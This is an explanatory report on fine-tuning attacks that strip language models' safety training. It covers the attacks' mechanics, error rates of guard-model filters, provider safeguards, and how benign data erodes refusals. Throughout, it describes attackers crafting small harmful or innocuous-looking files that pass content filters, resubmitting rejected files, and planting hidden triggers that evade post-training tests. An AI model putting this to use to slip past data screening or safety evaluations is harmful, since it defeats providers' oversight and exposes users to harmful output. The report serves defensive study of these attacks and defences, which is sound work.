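# Limits of harmful-data detection as a defence against fine-tuning attacks on language models

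## How can fine-tuning undo a model's safety training, and where can a provider step in?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task, such as sorting support tickets or writing clinical notes in a hospital's own format. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service in which a customer uploads data and the provider trains and hosts the adapted model. Customers can also change how the model responds to dangerous requests, on purpose or by accident. To prevent this, the provider can screen the uploaded data for harmful content. Screening stops some bad data but misses much of it, partly because the filters make mistakes and partly because data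 that looks harmless can also make the model less safe.

### From safety training to a hosted model

Developers first train a chat model on a very large body of text, from which it learns to continue text of almost any kind, including harmful text. Safety training later teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Developers usually do this by having the model imitate example conversations, some of which contain refusals, and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The harmful material from the first stage can remain in the weights after safety training, which mostly changes what the model does when someone asks for that material.

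Fine-tuning works on the same weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure down for a dataset in which each example has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u and a target response a. If θ stands for the weights of the original model, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

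The sum, which researchers call the loss, is small when the model gives a high probability to the responses in the customer's file. No term in it measures safety or keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The model will therefore refuse more often if the file contains refusals, and give more helpful answers to dangerous questions if the file contains those.

Many services use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that reduces computing needs by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. If a layer of the network normally multiplies its input by a matrix W, with LoRA it multiplies the input by W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A of rank 8 contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Leaving W fixed does not protect the safety training, because the layer's output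 depends on W + BA.

To fine-tune a provider's model, a customer writes a file with one example per line, uploads it, and picks a base model and a training method. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The provider trains the model on its own machines and saves a usable copy, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one full pass through the data). The provider keeps the weights, and the customer receives a name for the new model and sends requests to it as to any other.

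### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the defender controls. The usual one for fine-tuning attacks comes from the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The customer chooses only the dataset, in which a share p of the examples is harmful and the rest is ordinary task data. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the data. The survey includes the case p = 0, since ordinary data can also weaken safety training. It also assumes that the provider has a set of harmful questions, with both safe and harmful answers, for building defences. This set must not overlap with the attacker's data, or a test of the defence would prove little.

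A fine-tuning attack is the deliberate use of training data to weaken or remove a model's safety training. Customers can also do this through carelessness, for example by uploading years of chat logs that nobody has read. Huang and colleagues consider the careless case more common but the deliberate one more worrying for the provider, whose own servers deliver the harmful output and who may be liable for it. Unlike a careless customer, an attacker tries to get past the provider's filter and can change a rejected file and submit it again.

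Real services divide control between provider and customer less neatly. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says customers can set the batch size, the number of epochs and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, goes much further. VentureBeat reported that it gives customers control over the loss function and the training loop. A provider that gives customers this much control cannot rely on a defence built into the training algorithm, so it has to apply its defences to the data, the finished model and the way people use it.

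### What researchers measure

The main measure of damage is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Some papers report a similar "harmful score". Task performance is how well the fine-tuned model does the job the customer wanted. A defence has to keep the attack success rate low without reducing task performance much, since a model that refused every request would be safe but of no use to the customer.

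Detectors have two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that a detector passes as harmless, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful. If a provider deletes whatever the detector flags, the harmful share falls from p to

p′ = p·FNR / (p·FNR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)).

Suppose a hypothetical file has 10,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and the provider's detector has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2%. Removing the flagged examples would leave 10 harmful ones, reduce the harmful share of the file from 1% to about 0.1%, and discard 198 good examples. If the provider instead rejected any file with at least one flagged example, false positives would lead it to reject almost every honest customer's file of that size.

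In one experiment in the survey, Huang and colleagues tested how measures of damage change with p. They safety-trained Llama2-7B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mixing harmful question-and-answer pairs into a standard task of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. As p rose, the harmful score rose substantially, while accuracy on the labelling task hardly changed. A customer who checks only whether the model does its job would therefore miss the damage. The loss on the safety-training examples also rose, which Huang and colleagues interpret as forgetting. In a related run, training on harmful examples lowered the loss on harmful examples the model had never seen, so it was learning more than the particular answers in the file. Fine-tuning on film reviews alone did little harm, but they had chosen a low learning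 rate partly because it kept that harm small.

### The 2023 demonstration

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training on a commercial service is a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They took the examples from an existing research dataset and confirmed by hand that each was harmful.

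The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. None of the requests overlapped with the training examples. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5, a stricter measure than the usual attack success rate.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
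| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, the same attack took five weight updates. The team used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt does not explain the difference. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would fare, but the small quantity of data still matters for screening. Ten examples were enough to override most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, although Microsoft tells customers that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. Microsoft's claim may hold for learning a new task.

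These files were also among the easiest harmful data to detect, since every example was openly harmful (p = 1). OpenAI already screened training data at the time, but as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, the attacks triggered none of its checks. GPT-4 recognised all 100 examples as harmful when the team asked it to judge them, so a better filter would have stopped this attack. But the team also found that ten examples with no openly harmful content could pass every filter they tried and do nearly as much damage.

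The team told OpenAI about the results before publication. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) later published a policy brief on the study, which argued that fine-tuning access brings the risks of closed models nearer to those of models with public weights.

### Where a provider can act

A provider has five opportunities to prevent the damage or limit it:

- Before upload, it can vet customers and help them check their own files.
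- At upload, it can run a content filter, a classifier that judges a training example by what it says, or a detector that estimates what the example would do to the model.
- During training, it can restrict how far the weights move, or mix examples of refusals into the customer's data.
- After training, it can test the model, repair it, or decline to host it.
- In use, it can filter requests and responses and suspend accounts.

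Providers have not normally repaired a model's safety training after fine-tuning, a step called re-alignment. Huang and colleagues say this is because repeating the safety training for every job costs too much and may undo some of what the customer paid for. The checks that large providers document mostly happen when data is uploaded, after training, and while the model is in use.

### What the providers offer and check in late 2026

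OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service the 2023 study attacked, is shutting that service down. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027.

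While its fine-tuning service remains available, OpenAI tests each model after training. The test covers 13 categories, including self-harm instructions, threats and advice on illicit acts. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which one. The guide gives no figures for the thresholds.

Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud. In May 2026 it listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview, alongside open models such as Llama 3.3, and it was still adding features in April. Microsoft announced two safety checks when it opened GPT-4 to fine-tuning, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes them. Before training, a filter checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any exceeds a set severity. After training, an automated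 system holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful responses are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The second check can detect only behaviour that it provokes, and a model can be trained to misbehave mainly in response to a hidden trigger, a cue that ordinary tests do not include. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave responses with the highest harmfulness score to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests containing the trigger.

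Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of its Nova models on its Bedrock platform, according to AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026). Its documented safeguards mostly apply when a model is in use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content in requests and responses, which the company reserves the right to run on fine-tuned models. It also mentions automated tests that can fail a fine-tuning job when the model's responses conflict with the terms of the base model's developer. For checking training files before upload, AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* lists alerts for jailbreak prompts (text meant to get around a model's refusals) and sensitive information.

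Google also still offers supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's overview does not mention safety screening of the training data. Google may well screen it anyway, but a customer or outside researcher cannot tell from that page. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* explicitly give the company the right, but not the obligation, to monitor customers' content and use.

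Screening training data can also block honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help because a job kept failing over violent text that the organisation needed to build a classifier. The filter identified the text correctly, but it was a mistake to treat that content as proof of a harmful purpose. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes repeated rejections of an "unsafe training file" that the customer considered clean, with no explanation. Providers that tighten their filters can expect more such complaints.

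### Weights that anyone can download

Data screening can protect a model's safety training only while the provider keeps the weights to itself. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them on private hardware, where the developer sees neither the data nor the result. The developer can attach conditions, as in Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which binds anyone who downloads the company's weights, but these conditions don't let it check the training data. Microsoft and Google also fine-tune open models for customers. Any screening they do keeps harmful jobs off their own machines, but the same weights remain available elsewhere.

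## How accurate are the filters that screen training data, and why has little research gone into better ones?

The best-balanced content filters that outside researchers have measured miss roughly one harmful example in ten and flag between 4% and 15% of harmless ones. In a large training file, these errors leave dozens of harmful examples in place and make it impractical to reject the file because of a single flag. Researchers studying fine-tuning attacks have nonetheless concentrated on changing how the model trains or repairing it afterwards, and have done much less to improve the filters.

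### From text to a flag

Most content filters are now language models themselves. Developers take a fairly small model, fine-tune it on text labelled safe or unsafe, and release it as a "guard model". Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples. To screen a training file, a provider can give the guard model one example at a time, typically the user's message together with the target response. The guard model then predicts the next word, putting some probability on "unsafe" and some on "safe". Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of 13 models used as filters, turns such a pair of probabilities into one score:

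s = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

The filter flags the example if s is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it picks the more likely word. A general-purpose chat model can do the same job if prompted to choose between "flag" and "do not flag".

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful examples but also flags more harmless ones. Some developers choose this trade-off for their users. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with a strict version, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and a lenient version, which counts it as safe to avoid blocking too much. If a harmless example scores higher than a harmful one, any threshold that catches the harmful one also flags the harmless one, so only a classifier that ranks examples better can reduce both error rates at once.

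The scores can mislead a provider. All six of the main general-purpose models in Hu's comparison were overconfident, meaning that the probability they gave their answers was higher than the share of answers they got right. Rescaling the scores with one constant per model cut this mismatch by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but changed none of the decisions because it kept the examples in the same order. Rescaling helps a provider choose a sensible threshold, but it does not make the filter better at telling harmful text from harmless text.

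A filter's accuracy also depends on its list of prohibited content. ShieldGemma's policy covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A training example that teaches fraud may fall outside all four categories, but the provider would still count the failure to flag it as a miss.

### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with harm labels. They measured a false negative rate of 7.71% and a false positive rate of 3.64%, and concluded that simple filtering is not enough to solve the problem.

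Larger tests from 2026 mostly found higher error rates. Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful, and ran every general-purpose model on the same items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini did better than either but missed 19% of the harmful items.

Hu tested four specialised guard models, excluding a benchmark on everyday morality that they were not designed for. All four flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

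*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final responses, and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance between missing harmful text and flagging harmless text on prompts, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on responses. Reasoning was harder to classify. YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 13.65% of the harmful reasoning and flagged 15.77% of the harmless reasoning, which matters to any provider whose customers upload worked reasoning as training data. The labels in *TRACE* come mostly from a majority vote of three large language models, so the guard model may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

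The table applies some of these rates to the same hypothetical file of 10,000 training examples, 500 of them harmful.

| Filter | Measured by | False negative rate | False positive rate | Harmful examples left | Harmless examples removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails moderation model | Huang and colleagues | 7.71% | 3.64% | 39 | 346 |
| PolyGuard-8B (prompts) | Wu and colleagues | 9.58% | 9.11% | 48 | 865 |
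| YuFeng-XGuard-8B (responses) | Wu and colleagues | 10.60% | 14.76% | 53 | 1,402 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Hu | 19.4% | 9.7% | 97 | 922 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hu | 8.7% | 18.6% | 44 | 1,767 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hu | 7.5% | 27.2% | 38 | 2,584 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Hu | 54.1% | 9.8% | 271 | 931 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hu | 7.7% | 84.8% | 39 | 8,056 |

The rows come from different test sets, so they cannot be used to rank the filters. Hu's harmless items include prompts that another team wrote to provoke unnecessary refusals, so an ordinary customer's file would probably trigger fewer false positives. Still, the table shows why a false negative rate means little by itself. Llama-3.1-8B and the BeaverTails model would leave the same number of harmful examples in the file, but Llama-3.1-8B would also delete most of the customer's data.

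*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2025) reports an earlier test that is more directly about fine-tuning. It compared four filters on web text, requests to a model, and model responses: OpenAI's Moderation API, two versions of Llama Guard, and a small classifier called GPTFuzz. The filters were usually right more than 90% of the time on harmless text, but their results on harmful text varied widely. The Moderation API did well on toxic web text but much worse on requests and responses, GPTFuzz did well only on responses, and both versions of Llama Guard did poorly on all three. A training file for a chat model consists of requests and responses, so good performance on web text is little help to a provider.

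### What 39 missed examples could do

In the first row of the table, 7.71% of the 500 harmful examples, or about 39, pass the filter. The filter also wrongly flags 3.64% of the 9,500 harmless examples, or about 346, and the provider removes them. This leaves about 9,193 examples, of which 0.4% are harmful.

In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, ten harmful examples were enough to override most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The 39 here are almost four times as many, but they are mixed with some 9,150 harmless examples, while Qi's ten were the whole file. In the survey's own experiments, damage grew with the harmful share, so 39 examples in a large file may well do less harm than ten alone. How much less depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the rest of the data. The provider cannot count on this dilution, since the customer decides how much ordinary data to include.

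Gong and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on only ten harmful examples that both the Moderation API and the original Llama Guard had failed to flag. With examples from one public dataset, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 2% to about 65%. With examples from a second, it rose to about 23%. Ten random examples from the same datasets had raised it to about 91% and 8%, respectively. The missed examples were therefore less damaging than random ones from the first dataset but more damaging than random ones from the second. This is weak evidence about how damaging missed examples are in general, but it counts against assuming that filters miss only the mild cases.

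A provider choosing between filters has to weigh the two kinds of error. Hu does this with a cost formula. With p for the harmful share of the data and λ for how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive, the expected cost per item is

R = (1 − p)·FPR + p·λ·FNR.

When p is small, false positives dominate. At p = 1%, Gemma-2-9B is a better choice than OLMo-2-7B only if the provider considers a false negative more than about 37 times as bad as a false positive, even though OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items.

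The formula suits social media moderation, where each missed post does its own damage. It suits training data less well, because the damage does not grow in proportion to the number of misses. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost as harmful after training on ten harmful examples as after training on 100. A filter that cut the misses from 100 to ten would have achieved almost nothing there, while removing the last ten would have prevented nearly all the damage. Those files contained only harmful data, and in a mixed file the damage probably rises more gradually with the number of misses. But a provider that relies on filtering alone to prevent a fine-tuning attack may need a false negative rate far below what any filter in the table achieves.

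### Rejecting a file because of one flag

Instead of deleting flagged examples, a provider could reject any file that contains one. That would catch most files with more than a few harmful examples, since a single detection is enough. It would also reject nearly everybody else. With a false positive rate of 3.64%, the chance that a clean file of 100 examples produces no flags is

(1 − 0.0364)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025,

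or about 2.5%. For 95% of clean 100-example files to pass, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one harmless example in 2,000. For files of 10,000 examples it would have to be about one in 200,000.

This calculation assumes that the filter's errors on different examples are independent. In a real file they are not, because one customer's examples tend to resemble each other, so a filter that wrongly flags one is likely to flag others. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) illustrates how much the subject matters in its tests of HERALD, a detector that tracks how a model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. HERALD flagged none of the prompts in a set of maths problems or a set of coding tasks, but it flagged 3% to 6% of those in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. A maths tutor's file would probably pass a one-flag rule every time. For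 a clean file of 100 Alpaca-like prompts, a 5% false positive rate would again mean almost certain rejection.

Because errors cluster in this way, more than 2.5% of clean files would probably pass overall. Most rejections would affect customers who work with sensitive material, such as hospitals, law firms, content moderators and the Azure customer who needed violent text for a classifier.

A provider could require a minimum number of flags instead. In a clean file of 10,000 examples, the BeaverTails model's false positive rate would produce about 364 flags, with a standard deviation of about 19 if the errors are independent. If 500 of the examples were harmful, the total would rise to about 807, which is easy to notice. If ten were harmful, it would rise by about nine, well within the normal variation between clean files. A minimum therefore works against heavily contaminated files but does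 little against a handful of bad examples. A provider could also act only on severe content, as Microsoft's filter does, which reduces false positives but lets milder harmful content through.

People could also check the filter's decisions. If they read only the flagged examples, they can restore harmless data but won't see harmful data the filter missed. Hu instead tested sending people the examples a model was least certain about. With half of the items going to reviewers, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B's was still 24.7%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence. At that rate of review, people would have to read 5,000 examples from a file of 10,000.

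Reviewers would also spend much of their time on harmless text. In the worked example, 461 of about 807 flags, or 57%, are correct. If the file had 50 harmful examples instead of 500, only about 11% of the flags would be correct. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a similar problem with random social media posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% of them in one setting and 55.1% in another. Even at the lower rate, no more than one flag in 12 could have agreed with the annotators. Gemini 3.5 was an exception and stayed below 6% throughout, so large numbers of false positives are not inevitable.

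### Why test results may not hold for an attacker's data

An error rate describes how a filter performs on a particular set of data. ShieldGemma shows how much the choice of data can matter. In Hu's comparison, it missed half of the harmful items. Wu and colleagues found that its false positive rate was much higher than its false negative rate, and they criticise it for blocking too much. The two teams may also have set it up differently. A provider that had read only one of the papers would have the wrong idea of which error to expect.

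Accuracy also depends on the language of the text and the definition of harm. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of Polish prompts. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models could detect most of the threats in a benchmark and still do worse under a broader definition of harm. Benchmark threats often use explicit, standard wording, whereas the broader definition also covered less openly expressed hostility.

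These problems arise even when customers are not trying to get past the filter. An attacker has a reason to choose examples that the filter passes, and can try again after a rejection. The false negative rate on an attacker's file could therefore be anywhere up to 100%, whatever the rate on a benchmark. Huang and colleagues list several studies in which harmful training data passed content filters.

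*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a case in which a filter both flagged harmless examples and missed harmful ones. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 10.75% of an ordinary instruction dataset, including a passage reflecting on what death is. The researchers also made a version of the dataset in which 1% of the examples were adversarial, and the filter flagged none of that 1%. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed much useful data and slightly raised the proportion of harmful examples.

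### Few defences select the customer's data

The survey by Huang and colleagues has a table, updated into 2026, of 38 defences against harmful fine-tuning. One acts during pre-training, 11 act during the original safety training, 17 act while the customer's model trains, and nine repair the model afterwards. Only three (SEAL, SAFT and BDS) select or weight the examples in the customer's file. They go beyond an ordinary content filter by either analysing the model's internal representations or estimating how an example affects safety.

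The count is a rough guide, because Huang and colleagues describe the table as a selection and acknowledge that the first author alone collected the papers, which could introduce bias. At least four of the other 35 defences are that author's own earlier work. Some of those 35 also filter or curate data, but only the provider's data. One removes harmful text from the pre-training corpus, and another curates the material for safety training. Even so, three out of 38 is a small share for what is usually a provider's first line of defence. Huang and colleagues note that existing work concentrates on training methods, and they call for better filtering of user data. They suggest applying newer outlier-detection methods to the model's representations of the examples. Gong and colleagues also judged that defences based on detecting harmful data "remain underdeveloped".

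The imbalance looks smaller when research on content moderation is included. Companies and universities put considerable effort into the 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million. Developers built the guard models mainly to check chatbot conversations, but providers can also use them to screen training files. Few studies screen a training file and then measure how safe the resulting model is.

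### Possible explanations

None of these papers directly explains why so little research has gone into better filters, so any explanation is partly inference. Four possible reasons are commercial secrecy, a lack of shared benchmarks, customer privacy and the problems caused by false positives.

There is some evidence that providers keep their screening secret. Microsoft names the categories it screens for, but Google's overview of fine-tuning does not mention screening. Huang and colleagues state that OpenAI and Google both use guard models to filter uploaded data, though in another passage they say only that OpenAI "seems to be" doing so. Unless a provider discloses which filter it runs and at what threshold, outsiders cannot easily measure how well that filter works. It is less clear that this secrecy has held back research on new filters, because anyone can download all 18 guard models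 in TRACE, and Gong and colleagues tested OpenAI's Moderation API from outside the company.

The lack of shared benchmarks is better documented. Huang and colleagues point out that papers on harmful fine-tuning use different datasets and methods, which makes their results hard to compare. They call for a standard benchmark and mention a few early attempts at one. But the lack of a standard affects every kind of defence, and researchers have still produced dozens that change the training or repair the model. It may have slowed the whole field without explaining why filtering got so little attention.

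Privacy plausibly helps explain why little research has gone into better filters, though this is an inference. Customers' training files can contain medical notes, legal documents or private conversations, which a provider could hardly publish for research. The survey lists only public datasets as ordinary fine-tuning data, such as film reviews, news articles and school maths problems. Researchers can mix harmful examples into these and learn something about false negatives, but they learn much less about false positives, because a film review resembles a harmful request far less than a toxicology report does.

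False positives are a real problem, as complaints from Microsoft's and OpenAI's customers show, but their influence on research is again an inference. Providers, unlike academic researchers, lose customers when a filter rejects a good file, so they may prefer a defence that accepts the whole file and limits the damage during training. That kind of defence is also natural to study because, in the usual threat model, the provider controls the training algorithm.

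Another reason seems at least as important as these four: filtering can remove only examples that someone can recognise as harmful, and ordinary data can weaken safety training too. Huang and colleagues expect filtering to work mainly against harmful data, and they think that limiting how far the weights move could help with both harmful and harmless data. They base this judgement on how the methods work, because the published experiments do not allow a fair comparison. A researcher who agrees has good reason to work on training methods. These methods may also be more practical to study, because many need only a small open model and a public dataset, whereas training a competitive guard model can take a million or more labelled examples.

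### How far recent work has narrowed the gap

Content filters have improved a good deal, though not steadily. Wu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On final responses, the original Llama Guard (2023) scored 34.7%, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 (2024) scored 66.0%, Llama Guard 4 (2025) scored 62.9%, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B (2026) scored 86.1%. Providers that still use an older filter could probably reduce their errors by replacing it.

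Research aimed specifically at fine-tuning has also increased. BDS, which weights each training example by its estimated safety, appeared in October 2025, as did the paper on auditing agents. *CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful training data in the fine-tuned model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. One experiment used models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, a harmless legal persona, or random text. For the persona and the random text, the method found no signal distinguishable from normal. A comparison method that examined the model's output began to detect the medical advice only when it made up 7.5% of the training data. The auditing agents and CANARY examine a whole fine-tuning job or a finished model, so they supplement the screening of individual examples but don't make it more accurate.

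Little evidence yet links the accuracy of current filters to the safety of models trained on the data they let through. Gong and colleagues established such a link, but they used harmful examples missed by OpenAI's Moderation API and the 2023 version of Llama Guard. Providers would learn more from repeating that test with the best guard models of 2026, and with files that are mostly harmless, than from another benchmark of error rates.

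## Why can training data that looks harmless weaken a model's safety?

A content filter checks the text of each training example, but training on text that looks harmless can still make a model less safe. Ordinary instructions can reduce a model's refusals, flawed code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, and lists of numbers can pass on a trait of the model that generated them. Even a filter that classified every example correctly would therefore leave some risk. Researchers disagree about how large that risk is with an ordinary customer's data, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in training settings.

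### Content and effect

A training example that pairs a request for a holiday packing list with a neat bulleted answer contains nothing for a filter to flag. Training makes that answer more likely by adjusting weights that the model also uses for other requests, so the model may also become slightly more likely to answer a dangerous question directly. Conversely, a dangerous question followed by a refusal contains alarming text, but fine-tuning on it supports the model's safety training.

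For small steps, a sum describes the effect of a whole file fairly well. Let gᵢ be the gradient for example i, which gives the change in the loss on that example for a small change in each weight. Training on the example moves the weights by −ηgᵢ, where η is the learning rate. If v is a direction of length one in which the model refuses less, the example pushes the model that way by

dᵢ = −η gᵢ·v,

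and a file of N examples pushes it by about

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N.

A harmful-data filter scores each training example from its text alone. It doesn't measure how training on that example changes the model, and it ignores the other examples in the file. But the model's refusals depend on the combined effect of training on all the examples.

A harmful tendency can be very hard to detect in any single example even when it is clear in the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusals collapse when the total shift D reaches 50, and that a file has 10,000 examples whose shifts dᵢ average 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 46% of the examples push the model towards refusing more, but D still comes to about 100, twice the level at which refusals collapse. If the shifts are independent, the standard deviation of D is only 10, so in a file whose shifts averaged zero, D would usually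 stay within 20 of zero.

A detector that could measure each shift exactly would still help, because deleting the roughly 3% of examples with shifts above 0.2 would cut the total to just over 30. Effect-based detectors try to estimate such shifts from gradients.

The sum is only an approximation, because each update changes the weights at which training computes the next gradient. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which the curvature of the task's loss can steer later updates towards the weights that matter for safety, even if the first updates avoid them. The damage to safety then grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Roughly, this is because distance under steady acceleration grows with the square of time, and the loss near a minimum grows with the square of distance. The result holds only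 under the theory's conditions, so a provider cannot use it to determine how many epochs are safe.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured the drift in real models. They trained a copy of each model on harmful examples and took the change in its weights as a "danger" direction. Then they fine-tuned the original models on ordinary instructions and tracked how far the weights drifted in that direction. With Qwen3-8B and 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, the drift rose from 0 to about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. After that the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A safety test partway through training could therefore have given a misleadingly good result.

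All six combinations of three models and two datasets drifted towards danger, though not all of them collapsed late. The drift grew more slowly than the amount of data, from about 8 with 3,000 examples to about 12 with 50,000, so the simple sum overstates how far a larger dataset moves the model. The safety score still fell from 3.8 to −0.3 over that range.

### How much damage ordinary data does

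Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary data weakened its safety more for some types of request than for others. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school maths problems, film-review labels or code, and still higher rates when the training data also contained harmful examples. In an earlier run by Huang and colleagues, training on film reviews did little harm, but they used a low learning rate.

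*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects. It uses Alpaca's general instructions to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over two runs.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
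| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took about 25 weight updates, so a small file can do the damage if the updates are big enough. But these settings also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A customer would probably have rejected the Llama model trained on 5,000 examples. Qwen is more worrying because after 100 examples it answered most harmful requests but still scored 69.7% on MMLU, down from 74.3%.

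Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute most of the loss of safety to poor training settings. Standard fine-tuning on Dolly left Llama-2-7B-Chat with an attack success rate of 16.0%. Better settings, including learning rate and batch size, lowered the rate to 4.6%, and the model did slightly better on a general test of following instructions. On Alpaca, tuning the settings cut the rate from 18.5% to 8.1%. A third dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage even without tuning the settings. The attack success rate was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000.

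The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Kim and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.00005 made Llama-2 lose its safety early in training, and Guo and colleagues used that rate for full fine-tuning. The 75.4% that Guo and colleagues reported is best read as an example of what can happen with unsuitable settings, rather than a forecast for a typical hosted job.

Still, better settings did not make every model safe. Kim and colleagues' main measure counts a response as safe if it contains a refusal phrase. On WildJailbreak, which contains prompts written to get around refusals, Llama still gave harmful responses 48.9% of the time with the better settings, compared with 57.5% under standard settings. Microsoft's Phi-3, also trained with better settings, still gave harmful responses to 18.3% of plainer harmful requests. Wang and colleagues saw safety collapse with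 LoRA at a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs.

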